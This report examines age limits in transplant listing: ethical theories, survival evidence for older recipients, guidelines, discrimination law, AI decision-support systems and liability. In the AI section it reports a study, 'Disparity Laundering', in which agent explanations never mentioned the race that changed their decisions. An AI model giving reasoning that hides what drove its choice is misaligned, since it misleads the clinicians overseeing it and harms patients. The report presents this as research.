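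*Age rationing and prudential lifespan account in Norman Daniels’ Just health* stresses that Daniels does not treat population ageing as a moral reason to cut older people's care.

The argument is harder to apply to people who are already old when a rule begins. A patient who is 72 on the first day of an age limit is harmed by it without having benefited from it when younger. Prudent people might also disagree about age limits, since some would accept a greater risk of dying at 50 for a better chance of reaching 90. Daniels replies that age rationing is acceptable only as part of a scheme that covers people's whole lives, in a society whose institutions are otherwise reasonably just. This answers much of the objection, but Daniels accepts that his argument then doesn't justify individual hospitals or doctors in setting their own age limits.

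### Equal claims

In the same book, Harris also gave the case against counting age, arguing that everyone's wish to stay alive deserves equal respect. On this view, a 72-year-old who wants to live has as much to lose as a 30-year-old, because each would lose all the life they have left. A later article, *Combatting Covid-19*, attacks a vaccine proposal by Emanuel and others that treated preventing premature deaths as especially urgent, calling the proposal "gratuitously and unethically selective".

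If everyone has an equal claim, a hospital could choose among suitable patients by lottery. Persad and colleagues object to a lottery between someone who could gain 40 years and someone who could gain only 4 months, or between a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old. They also reject choosing by waiting time, because it favours people who are well off and well informed.

Defenders can accept that a hospital should not operate when a transplant is very unlikely to work, since refusing protects the patient and does not rank the value of lives. They have more difficulty explaining why a gain of 4 months should count for as much as a gain of 40 years. They can say that any rule that compares gains will repeatedly sacrifice people who are old or already ill, while a lottery gives each of them a chance.

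### What older patients gain from a kidney

Most of these positions depend partly on how much a transplant helps older people. Researchers can't ethically assign patients at random to a transplant or to dialysis, so they compare patients who received kidneys with those who did not.

Strohmaier, Wallisch and colleagues (2022), in *Survival Benefit of First Single-Organ Deceased Donor Kidney Transplantation*, did this with records of 4,445 Austrian adults on the waiting list. Each time someone received a kidney, they compared that person with patients who had been on the list for at least as long and were still waiting. They adjusted for age and other illnesses, and stopped following the patients in the waiting group if they later received a transplant. The table gives the average number of extra years that patients lived over the next ten years with a transplant, compared with staying on dialysis:

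| Age | Extra years lived over ten years | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.57 | −0.14 to 1.84 |
| 50 | 2.03 | 1.56 to 2.55 |
| 60 | 3.01 | 2.50 to 3.54 |
| 70 | 2.48 | 1.88 to 3.04 |

Patients aged 70 gained about as much as those aged 50. But the ten-year limit, like the five-year limit in the UK liver score, excludes most of what the youngest patients gain.

Strohmaier and colleagues note that a French study found an average gain of only 6.8 months over ten years. Patients in that study's dialysis group could receive a kidney later, which could explain part of the difference from the Austrian result. The Austrian comparison is closer to the real choice for a patient whom a hospital refuses to list, because she will get no kidney from a deceased donor unless another hospital lists her.

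Other studies also favour transplants for older people. *Kidney Transplant Outcomes in Recipients Over the Age of 70* cites a 2007 US study in which recipients over 70 had a 41 per cent lower risk of death than similar candidates who stayed on the waiting list. It adds that nobody has established the age at which this advantage disappears. *The perioperative management of geriatric patients in transplantation surgery* reports that, among US patients aged 75 and over, nearly 60 per cent survived five years with a kidney from a living donor, compared with 40 per cent with one from a deceased donor and just under 30 per cent on the waiting list. Survival was as low as 12.5 per cent among those whom hospitals had judged ineligible or not selected. These groups differed in health from the start, so the gaps in survival overstate the benefit of a transplant.

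The benefit of a transplant also depends on the quality of the kidney. A Belgian study, *Does kidney transplantation with a standard or expanded criteria donor improve patient survival?*, followed patients through the median waiting time and three more years. Among those aged 65 or over, 24.6 per cent of those on dialysis died, compared with 16.3 per cent of those who received a standard kidney and 20.5 per cent of those who received an "expanded criteria" kidney, usually from an older or less healthy donor. Only the benefit of a standard kidney was statistically significant. The KDIGO guideline cites a more favourable comparison of 823 recipients of kidneys from donors over 65 with similar patients on the waiting list. Those who stayed on dialysis had 2.66 times the risk of death.

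In the Belgian study and several others, a transplant also raised the risk of death for the first few months. A patient with a short life expectancy might therefore die before she could benefit. A hospital that refused her a transplant for that reason would be protecting her rather than rationing kidneys.

Living donors change the moral question, because a kidney given to a particular patient usually isn't available to anyone else. Betjes, Kho and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant Candidates of 70+ Years Have Superior Survival*, followed 349 recipients aged 70 or over in Rotterdam. Excluding recipients who died with a working kidney, 98 per cent of the kidneys from living donors were still working after five years, compared with 85 per cent of those from deceased donors. If the 72-year-old had a willing donor, younger patients' claims would give the hospital almost no reason to refuse her.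 It would still have to consider whether the operation was safe for her and whether the donor's risk was worth taking.

### Age, frailty and other illness

Age helps predict survival after a transplant even when researchers account for other illnesses. *Long-Term Results of Kidney Transplantation in the Elderly* reports that 78.1 per cent of recipients over 70 survived for five years, slightly less than the rate for recipients a decade younger. Age still predicted death after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

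Frailty provides information that age does not. In *Frailty and Mortality in Kidney Transplant Recipients* (2015), McAdams-DeMarco and colleagues followed 537 patients and found that frail recipients had 2.17 times the risk of death of non-frail recipients, after adjusting for age and other factors. In the US kidney score, a patient without diabetes would have to be about 16 years older for the risk to rise that much. This comparison is rough because the estimates come from different studies and the frailty estimate is imprecise, ranging from almost no effect to more than four times the risk.

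For liver recipients aged 70 or over, recent evidence suggests that other illnesses, the severity of the liver disease and general fitness predict outcomes more reliably than age alone. The KDIGO guideline suggests assessing every kidney candidate for frailty, but describes the evidence as weak and calls for research on better ways to predict how older candidates will do. Age is therefore a reasonable input to a survival model, but a model that uses it without a measure of frailty will underestimate survival for many fit older people and overestimate it for frail ones.

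### Age limits in guidelines and in practice

None of the main guidelines sets an absolute age limit, but the guidelines for lungs are the most cautious:

- **Kidney:** KDIGO recommends against excluding anyone because of age alone, as described in the first section.
- **Liver:** Guidelines from the American Society of Transplantation and the American Association for the Study of Liver Diseases accept patients over 70 as candidates if they have no other significant illness.
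- **Lung:** The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT) took a similar position in 2015, according to *Recent advances in lung transplantation*, but warned that people over 75 were unlikely to be candidates. It treated an age over 65 as a reason for caution if the patient also had little physical reserve. Its 2021 update lists an age over 70 among the factors that substantially increase risk.

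Guidelines once advised against transplanting both lungs in people over 60, or one lung in people over 65, according to *Lung Transplantation Outcomes in Recipients Aged 70 Years or Older*. As those limits relaxed, the share of the US lung waiting list aged 65 or over rose from 18.6 per cent in 2011 to 33.0 per cent in 2020. Elsewhere, lung transplants are still unusual for people over 70. A programme in Prague performed only 12 between January 2012 and July 2025, and 73 per cent of the recipients survived for a year, according to *Lung transplantation in recipients aged ≥70 years*.

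Kidney centres also differ widely in how they evaluate candidates. Across 20 studies of their practice since 2013, obesity and factors related to age were common reasons for keeping patients off the waiting list, although fewer centres used a strict cut-off for either. KDIGO cites evidence that fewer than 5 per cent of UK dialysis patients over 65 were on the list. Many of the others were probably too ill for surgery, so the figure doesn't prove discrimination, but it shows that listing rates can be very low even when guidelines set no age limit.

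### What the law allows

In the United States, the Age Discrimination Act of 1975 forbids age discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly every transplant hospital. It protects people of all ages, but it has exceptions. A programme may consider age if it reasonably needs to for its normal operation or to achieve an objective set by statute. It may also rely on a reasonable factor other than age, such as heart disease, even if doing so affects older people more.

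Federal health regulations allow a hospital to use age under the first exception only if it can show four things:

1. It uses age to measure or approximate some other characteristic.
2. It needs to know that characteristic for the programme's normal operation or statutory objective.
3. Age is a reasonable way to approximate it.
4. Measuring it directly for each person would be impractical.

A survival model could meet this test, because nobody can directly measure how long a patient will live. A fixed age limit of 70 would probably fail the fourth part if it was meant to exclude frail people, because the hospital can assess frailty. A limit based on fair innings would probably fail the first part, because it would not use age to estimate anything else. This may help explain why the federal government objected to age matching in the US kidney reform, but the final system could still use age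 to predict survival.

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act also forbids discrimination in health programmes on several grounds, including age. A 2024 rule issued under it covers "patient care decision support tools", a term that includes paper scoring sheets as well as AI models. From 1 May 2025, the rule required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use age, race, sex or certain other characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. It did not ban these inputs. The hypothetical hospital would have had to know that its model used age and take reasonable steps to reduce the risk, such as checking the model's accuracy for people over 70 or adding a measure of frailty.

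Since October 2012, the UK's Equality Act 2010 has covered age discrimination against adults in services in England, Wales and Scotland. The National Health Service has no general exemption. The Act allows an organisation to treat people differently because of age if this is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, but it has no equivalent defence for direct discrimination by race or sex.

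Making good use of scarce organs is almost certainly a legitimate aim. A fixed age limit would be harder to justify as proportionate, because a hospital could usually achieve the same aim by assessing each patient. Age may be easier to defend as a moral reason under the British test than under the American one, since a court could in principle accept the fair distribution of years of life as a legitimate aim. No court appears to have decided this for organ transplants. Public bodies in Britain must also consider how their policies affect different age groups, including the young adults who did badly under the liver score.

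### Applying the arguments to the 72-year-old

The five positions would treat the hypothetical patient differently, and each would need facts that the hospital's screen does not show:

| Position | Should the hospital refuse to list her? | Further facts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise life-years | Only if other patients would gain more from every kidney she might receive | Her expected survival with and without a transplant, and theirs |
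| Fair innings | No, but most younger patients should rank ahead of her | The length of a fair innings; for Williams, her past and expected health |
| Daniels | Not on its own authority | Whether a public scheme rations by age over whole lives |
| Complete lives | No, unless her prognosis is very poor, but she should have low priority | Her prognosis, and the ages and prognoses of the others |
| Equal claims | No, if a transplant is likely to work | Whether she can survive surgery and benefit from it |

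Fair innings and complete lives are arguments about who should come first when patients compete for the same organ. They can justify giving a kidney to a 30-year-old instead of the 72-year-old, but not refusing her a kidney that every younger patient's hospital has declined. Persad and colleagues suggest that lotteries could ensure that people of every age have some chance of being saved. They also criticise physicians who quietly keep old people off waiting lists, or who wrongly claim that other illnesses would make a transplant harmful to them. They want any rationing to be explicit and public.

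A hospital could reply that evaluating and monitoring patients takes staff time, and that listing someone who will never receive an offer has little point. That would be a good reason to refuse a patient who had almost no chance of a kidney. It is weaker in the 72-year-old's case, because the US kidney score would affect her rank for only about a fifth of kidneys.

The hospital's cut-off is also based on the wrong quantity for most of these arguments. It uses her expected survival after a transplant, but maximising life-years depends on how much longer she would live with a transplant than on dialysis. Suppose she would live 4.5 years with a kidney and 2 without one, while a 50-year-old would live 12 years with a kidney and 10 without. A cut-off of 5 years would exclude her and admit the 50-year-old, although she would gain 2.5 years and the 50-year-old only 2.

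## Should AI models help choose who gets a transplant?

The hypothetical hospital could replace its survival model with a system that reads a patient's whole file and discusses it, as a selection committee would. Researchers have built such systems from language models. The best-known one predicted survival well among people who had received transplants, but this is weak evidence that it would do so for people whom committees refused. Language models also differ in how they weigh age, drinking and family against each other.

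### A simulated liver committee

The University Health Network experiment, mentioned in the first section, used four agents acting as a liver specialist, a surgeon, a cardiologist and a social worker. *Agentic AI for interdisciplinary clinical decision support in high-stakes care* (Kolbinger and Kather, 2026) describes how it worked. The agents read standardised summaries of patients from the US transplant registry and jointly recommended or declined a transplant. They were supposed to recommend one if it was likely to improve survival at six months or one year, and to decline if a condition ruled it out or the patient would not benefit.

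The real patients in the test had all received livers between 2004 and 2023. The researchers also invented patients with conditions that rule out a transplant, to see whether the system would turn them down. There were 8,412 cases:

| What the system had to identify | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Conditions that rule out a transplant | 98.2% |
| Benefit at six months | 94.9% |
| Benefit at one year | 92.0% |

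The last two figures are less impressive than they look because most liver recipients survive for well over a year. If 90 per cent of the recipients in the test lived for a year, a program that recommended a transplant for everyone would be right 90 per cent of the time without predicting any deaths. The share of early deaths that the system predicted would be a better measure.

The word "benefit" is also too strong. York University's *Can AI reduce bias in liver transplant waitlists?* says that the system predicted survival after a transplant, but a patient who lived for a year with a new liver might have lived that long without one.

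According to UHN, most of the system's errors involved patients with cancer or a complicated medical history. Committees most need advice about these patients, who include many older candidates. The team is now testing the system at hospitals in several countries. Hasjim, Azarfar and colleagues posted a first version of the study, *The AI Agent in the Room*, in December 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since then.

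Kolbinger and Kather call the system's decisions fair overall, but it recommended transplants somewhat less often for women, Hispanic and multiracial patients, and people with bile duct diseases. It also recommended them less often for people from wealthier areas and people whose education ended with grade school. *When AI Decides Who Gets an Organ*, a position paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, is more critical. It argues from a simulated liver committee that such systems can systematically disadvantage patients because the agents rely on non-clinical facts such as insurance type, education and neighbourhood deprivation.

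Neither account reports a disadvantage for older patients, though this doesn't show that the agents treated them equally. Insurance type could also reveal a patient's age, because most Americans qualify for Medicare at 65.

Kolbinger and Kather hope that physicians will be able to check the agents' written reasoning. *Disparity Laundering* (2026) gives a reason for doubt. In one experiment, groups of agents assessed 120 cases, each in two versions, one describing the patient as Black and the other as white. The agents wrote 1,983 explanations where the decisions diverged, and none mentioned race or any other demographic term, so a physician reading them would have found only ordinary clinical reasoning.

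A hospital could look for a similar problem with age by submitting the same file twice, once with the patient's age as 72 and once as 52. Some difference in the results would be reasonable, since age helps predict survival, but the hospital could check whether the difference was larger than the evidence supports.

### The patients missing from the test

*Using Bayesian Sequential Logistic Regression to Model the Organ Transplant Selection Process* (2026) follows a group of liver patients through each stage of selection. Doctors referred 3,429 people, of whom 1,593 went on to evaluation, 1,517 to committee review and 757 to the waiting list. A test using only the transplant recipients from this group would leave out at least 2,672 people, including the half of the committee's cases who never reached the list.

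Those people differ from the recipients in ways that the records may not show. Suppose the committee meets two 72-year-old women with identical files. It puts the one who walks in briskly on the waiting list and refuses the one who needs help to stand up. The first woman lives for years with her new liver. A model fitted to the records would predict the same outcome for the second.

The model could also underestimate how well fit older people would do after a transplant. If committees had refused nearly everyone over 70, developers would have few older recipients to train it on. It could still score very well in a test on past recipients, because so few of them would be over 70.

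Researchers face the same problem when they test a language model that learned medicine from textbooks and articles, because they still have no transplant outcomes for the people whom committees refused. They could check whether the model refuses the same people, but this would only measure its agreement with the committees.

Differences between hospitals offer a partial solution. If a lenient hospital lists patients whom a strict one would refuse, those patients' outcomes are evidence about the strict hospital's refusals. But the comparison provides little evidence about patients whom every hospital refuses.

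The problem is smaller when a team decides whether to accept an organ offered to a patient, because a patient whose team declines stays on the list and in the records. The University of Oxford's *Transplant* describes models that Oxford researchers are developing for this decision. They trained the models on 20 years of UK registry data to predict whether a kidney patient will have a successful transplant, leave the waiting list or die, so that physicians can compare accepting a kidney with waiting for a better one. The models also show how uncertain each prediction is and which factors influenced it. Patients whose teams decline kidneys may still differ from those whose teams accept them, but researchers can at least see what happened to both groups.

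### How language models weigh one patient against another

Even accurate predictions would not settle which patient should come first. In the kidney experiment mentioned in the first section, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared people's choices with those of nine language models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

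When two patients differed only in age or only in how much they drank, the models generally chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. They were less consistent about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents, while most people preferred those with more.

Larger differences appeared when the models had to trade one characteristic against another. Dickerson and colleagues used eight imaginary patients. Each was 30 or 70 years old, drank once a month or five times a day, and was either healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The 289 people in the comparison usually put age first, but they might choose the 70-year-old if the 30-year-old drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission. Both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, regardless of age.

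DeepSeek would therefore choose a heavy-drinking 30-year-old over a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank, while Llama would choose the 70-year-old. A hospital that picked one of these models for its price or speed would also be adopting a policy on age, perhaps without knowing it.

In cases designed to divide opinion, the models gave more weight than people did to the years a patient would gain and the hours she would work after the transplant, and less to how long she had waited. Neither set of priorities is correct just because it is common, and most of the people in these studies came from rich Western countries. But a hospital that used such a model could not claim to be applying the public's values.

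The models' answers also varied much less than people's. In the simplest test, 17 per cent of people's answers went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2 to 6 per cent of the models'. The models rarely gave an undecided answer, even when Dickerson and colleagues offered "I need more information" instead of a coin flip.

This consistency has a drawback. When one committee refuses a patient, she can try another hospital, where different people may see her case differently. If both hospitals used the same model with similar instructions, the second would probably refuse her too.

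Other experiments suggest that language models lean towards maximising total benefit. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah found in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* that several leading models, when told to divide resources fairly, tended to favour collective welfare over equal shares. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) includes an example in which an agent had to choose among kidney patients aged 50, 80 and 90. It gave the 50-year-old a probability of 80 per cent and the other two 10 per cent each, citing life expectancy, although it acknowledged that the older patients had strong health indicators. One answer proves little about models generally, but it shows that a model can let age outweigh the other information in a patient's file.

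The wording of the task can also matter. When researchers asked three language models to rank everyone waiting for a kidney instead of choosing one recipient, some demographic preferences reversed. A hospital that tested its model on pairs of patients could not assume the results would hold for a full waiting list.

The nine models in the kidney experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may weigh these characteristics differently. This is another problem for hospitals, because each upgrade could change which patients get priority without anyone deciding to change the policy.

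### How well do people choose?

Human decisions also have faults. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) reports a kidney surgeon's account of being woken at three in the morning to decide which of his patients should get a kidney. He had only a few minutes, which was not enough time to read their charts, and he presumably liked some patients more than others. Committees have more time, but their members seldom read everything, and some members' opinions carry more weight than others'.

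Adam and his colleagues' study of organ offers, described in the first section, covered 102,823 candidates for livers, 32,268 for hearts and 25,780 for lungs. Besides the lower odds of acceptance for Black patients, they found that physicians were more likely to accept an organ when the donor and patient were of the same race. They also found that scores such as MELD leave out some clinical problems that make Black patients harder to match. MIT reports that transplant centres varied widely in how often they accepted offers and how much risk they would take.

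In a separate study, Khadijah Breathett and her colleagues looked only at the first heart offered to each of 14,890 US transplant candidates. medwireNews reports that teams were less likely to accept the offer for Black patients than for white patients, and for men than for women, after the researchers adjusted for differences between donors, patients and offers. The researchers consider bias a potential contributor.

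There is less direct evidence about the committees that decide on listing. Mamatha Bhat, a leader of the simulated committee project, said in a talk summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium* that hidden biases and different practices between centres make their discussions inconsistent. *Using Bayesian Sequential Logistic Regression to Model the Organ Transplant Selection Process* found that non-clinical disparities built up throughout the process, beginning with the step from referral to evaluation. A better committee would not help patients who drop out before it meets. *Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Sample Selection Bias* (2025) addresses how these early losses can distort estimates of unfairness among the patients who remain.

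These studies show that committees make mistakes, so a hospital shouldn't judge an AI system against a perfect committee. However, the studies mostly concern race, sex and social circumstances, and they don't show how committees treat a fit 72-year-old.

Kolbinger and Kather suggest using the agents' recommendation as a second reading of the file. A cautious hospital could apply this only to refusals. The committee would decide first, then discuss again any patient it had refused but the system would have listed. The system could therefore never keep anyone off the list. The hospital would have to find time for these discussions and check whether the system helped some groups of refused patients more than others. Listing more people would also increase competition for organs.

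### Learning from past decisions or following stated aims

Developers can give an AI system values in two basic ways. They can train it on past decisions, so that it learns to choose as committees have, or they can program it with stated aims and weights. *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues, 2023) compares the two. Its example of the second is a system that gives urgency 70 per cent of the weight and predicted survival 30 per cent. The US lung score already works in a similar way.

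If the system learned from past decisions, people wouldn't have to agree on how much weight to give each factor, but it would copy the faults in those decisions. Training it on many committees' decisions could dilute the prejudices of any one committee, but not those that most of them share. If committees across the country had been reluctant to list people over 70, the system would learn that reluctance. Deleting age from the files might not help, because insurance type and years of illness would still give clues to a patient's age. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg add that a system which finds its own patterns in people's judgments can't give reasons that a refused patient would recognise.

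Such a system is also hard to change. A health service that wanted to put more older people on the transplant waiting list would need examples of decisions made under the new policy to retrain it, and those would not exist yet.

Someone has to choose a system's stated aims, and people disagree about them. Ideas such as justice are difficult to turn into numbers, and the system will not account for anything its designers leave out. The stated aim of the UK's liver score was to maximise the benefit of transplants, but its five-year limit put young patients at a disadvantage for years. Once critics had identified the limit, though, anyone could understand the objection, and the agency could change the rule without waiting for committees to behave differently.

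If a language model acts as a member of a transplant committee, its developers may instruct it to consider survival, but its training determines how much weight it gives to age or family, and nobody has stated what that weight is.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose a hybrid approach in which researchers would survey people to find out which characteristics they consider morally relevant, and then train a system to predict how people would judge cases if they were informed, rational and impartial. This approach would exclude characteristics that most people reject, such as race, but it wouldn't settle how much age should count, because informed and impartial people disagree about that.

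Dickerson and colleagues tested a simpler version of the idea by training four language models on 3,960 choices made by 132 people. Training raised the share of choices that the best model, Qwen3 14B, predicted correctly from 58 to 77 per cent. A decision tree, a much simpler model that people can read as a series of yes-or-no questions, reached 78 per cent. The trained language models also began to express indecision, but mostly in cases where people had made a choice. A hospital that used the language model for this task would lose the ability to inspect the rules without gaining any accuracy.

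The case for machine learning is stronger when a model supplies predictions to a formula whose aims people have set. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues cite models that predicted deaths on the liver waiting list more accurately than MELD, and others that mostly outperformed existing scores at predicting survival after a transplant. *From prediction to practice* (2026), a review of AI in liver transplantation, warns that models for matching donors and recipients often don't work as well in new settings. A hospital would therefore have to test a model on its own patients, but this wouldn't fill the gap in the evidence about refused patients.

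### What the public accepts

Public opinion matters because transplants depend on people's willingness to donate. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues surveyed 200 UK adults online and excluded 28 who failed attention checks. Of the remaining 172 respondents, 69.2 per cent found AI acceptable in liver allocation, compared with 84.3 per cent for AI in medicine generally.

Most respondents expected AI to be more consistent and less biased than people. But 73.3 per cent thought it less likely to consider the nuances of individual cases, and 61.6 per cent agreed that it would dehumanise healthcare. They valued accuracy most in a decision-maker and empathy least. 40.7 per cent preferred a system that learns from past human decisions, 34.9 per cent preferred one with programmed objectives, and the rest were neutral. Most thought that younger patients should have priority, whether a committee or an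 AI system decided.

About one in ten said they would be less likely to donate their organs if AI were used. The researchers note that a fall in donation that large would do serious harm, although some of these people might not have donated anyway.

The sample was small, and 88.4 per cent of respondents were white. The margin of error was about 7 percentage points, so support in the population could be from 62 to 76 per cent, even if the sample was otherwise representative. The question about whether AI was acceptable offered no human alternative, because earlier studies had found that people generally prefer human decision-makers when they have the choice. Respondents answered before ChatGPT became widely known, so few of them can have been imagining a committee of language models.

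Respondents' clearest demand was for human control, with 87.2 per cent agreeing that a transplant committee should be able to override the AI system. A committee could not override the UK's existing liver score for patients on the main list.

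## Who is responsible when an algorithm advises and a patient is harmed?

A patient cannot sue an algorithm that gave bad advice about her care. *Artificial intelligence in hospitals* explains that AI has no legal personality, so it cannot own assets or hold insurance to compensate anyone. She has to sue the physician who took the advice, the hospital that used the software, the company that made it or, if the algorithm allocates organs, the public body that set the rule instead. Each claim requires different proof, and she could lose all of them even if the advice was plainly wrong.

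### Eight combinations of advice and response

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, set out the cases that lawyers still start from. In their example, software recommends a dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. The cases differ in whether the dose matches the standard of care (the conduct expected of a reasonably competent clinician), whether the advice is right for her, and whether the physician follows it.

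| Software recommends | Advice is | Physician | Care she gives | Harm to patient | Physician probably liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Right | Follows | Standard | No | No |
| Standard care | Right | Rejects | Non-standard | Yes | Yes |
| Standard care | Wrong | Follows | Standard | Yes | No |
| Standard care | Wrong | Rejects | Non-standard | No | No |
| Non-standard care | Right | Follows | Non-standard | No | No |
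| Non-standard care | Right | Rejects | Standard | Yes | No |
| Non-standard care | Wrong | Follows | Non-standard | Yes | Yes |
| Non-standard care | Wrong | Rejects | Standard | No | No |

A physician faces liability only if she departs from standard care and the patient is harmed. If she rejects correct but unusual advice from an AI, the patient suffers but she is probably not liable. MedTech Dive, in its summary of the article, notes that this gives physicians a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway.

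Price and colleagues expected the law to change as AI became part of ordinary care. According to HealthExec, they thought courts would accept AI advice as a defence for unusual care well before holding anyone liable for rejecting it.

The table depends on everyone knowing what standard care is. But some competent transplant teams would put a fit 72-year-old with kidney failure on the waiting list, and others might not. English courts generally don't find a doctor negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same, provided their view stands up to logical analysis. Under that test, a physician could sometimes defend either listing her or refusing to.

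### What a patient must prove against the physician

In both the United States and Germany, the patient must show that the physician owed her a duty of care, breached it and injured her as a result. In the US, a jury often hears rival experts and then decides whether there was a breach. German judges usually appoint an independent expert, whose opinion is often decisive.

Bad advice from software is not a defence in itself. Pye (2026) reports in *Doctors cannot blame faulty AI tool for negligence, legal experts warn* that UK medical defence organisations, which support doctors facing claims, tell doctors to treat AI as "just another tool".

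US medical boards take a similar position. In 2024 guidance, the Federation of State Medical Boards said that physicians who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding to its advice appropriately. They should be able to give a reason for following the advice and should document their reasons for departing from it. Boards do not award compensation, but a patient's lawyer could cite the guidance as evidence of what a careful physician does.

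### How mock jurors judge physicians

Few real negligence cases involving medical AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) used the ovarian cancer example. Each participant read one of four versions, in which the software recommended either the usual dose or one five times as large, and the physician accepted or rejected the recommendation. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

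Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment and added German adults and German physicians. Higher ratings are better for the physician:

| Participants | Accepted usual dose | Rejected usual dose | Accepted unusual dose | Rejected unusual dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
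| 1,202 US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| 1,358 German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| 248 German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

Rejecting the usual dose got the lowest rating in every group, as Price and colleagues would have predicted. They would also have expected rejecting an unusual dose to be safer for physicians than accepting it, but there was little sign of that. In 2020, US participants rated accepting the unusual dose higher.

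Tacconelli and colleagues describe their US results as a replication. Although the order of the four ratings is the same, the penalty for rejecting the usual dose fell from 1.9 points to 0.7. Attitudes may have changed, but the two surveys also recruited people differently.

Both experiments greatly simplify a trial. Participants heard no rival experts, did not deliberate, and gave ratings rather than verdicts. In the first study, 693 of the 2,060 people who finished the survey failed comprehension checks, which real jurors do not have to pass.

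A second group of researchers asked for something closer to a verdict. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment about radiologists who missed an abnormality. In one version 652 people read about a brain bleed, and in the other 682 people read about cancer. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient or family:

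| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and only 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A radiologist who disagreed with a correct AI was in a weaker legal position than one who had no AI. Telling participants about the AI's false alarms removed that disadvantage in the brain bleed case but helped much less in the cancer case. A hospital that records its model's error rates therefore helps its physicians in court as well as in the clinic, although the figures may not always persuade a jury.

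The order in which a physician and an AI review a scan also affects how people judge the physician. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a March 2026 study in which 282 people considered a similar brain bleed case. When the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75 per cent found that she had failed in her duty. When she had looked both before and after the AI's warning, 53 per cent did, although she missed the bleed both times. Recording an independent judgment first, one of the safeguards discussed earlier, might therefore protect physicians legally.

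Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, warns that these attitudes discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI, which leads to unnecessary tests for patients. The same pressure could do more harm in a transplant hospital, where agreeing with the software can mean withholding treatment. This is an extrapolation, because none of the experiments involved refusing to put a patient on a transplant list.

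### The hospital

A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong. The patient then has to prove the same things as in a claim against the physician. Many US physicians are independent contractors, and a hospital often isn't liable for their negligence unless the patient reasonably believed that the physician worked for the hospital.

The hospital itself can also be negligent. It might have bought a model without checking its accuracy for older patients, set a cut-off without good reason, or given physicians too little time to review the output. These failures are often easier to prove than a physician's inattention, because purchasing records and meeting minutes may document them.

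Guidance from accreditors could clarify what a careful hospital does. In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommended that hospitals test AI tools and monitor them in use. In Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*, Glenn Cohen, who co-wrote the 2019 article, says the Joint Commission has not yet required this for accreditation. He has heard from large hospital systems that properly vetting a complex algorithm can cost $300,000 to $500,000. Small hospitals may have to forgo the software or use it without the checks that a court might later expect.

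Pitts and Hennessy (2026) conclude that under California's new laws, hospitals and clinics will share responsibility with developers for AI used in patient care. AB 1979 requires hospitals and clinics to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' judgment. A patient could try to use a breach of that duty as evidence of negligence, but she would still have to prove that the breach caused her injury.

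### The developer in American courts

A claim against the developer usually requires proof that the software was defectively designed or came with inadequate warnings. A wrong prediction about one patient is weak evidence of either, because a score such as EPTS can be wrong about many people even when it works as designed. The patient would have a stronger case if she could show that the model consistently underestimated survival for people like her.

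She would face other obstacles in the United States. Courts have disagreed about whether software alone is a product. Federal law blocks many state claims over devices that passed the FDA's most demanding form of approval. Under the "learned intermediary" rule, a company can often meet its duty to warn by informing the physician instead of the patient.

US courts have nevertheless decided cases about medical software. In 2024, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford reviewed about 800 tort cases involving software and found about 50 that concerned physical injuries. Most of these involved conventional software. In *Singh v. Edwards Lifesciences*, a fault in a heart monitor's software caused a catheter to overheat and burn a patient's heart during surgery. The jury found against the company, which had known about the fault, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2009.

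In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), the plaintiffs claimed that the design of a hospital ordering program had misled clinicians about when a patient's care would begin, and a federal appeals court allowed the claim to continue. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), Washington's Supreme Court held that the maker of a surgical robot had to warn the hospital that bought it as well as the surgeon. That reasoning could help patients in AI cases, because a hospital is better placed than a physician to act on a warning that a model is unreliable for some age group.

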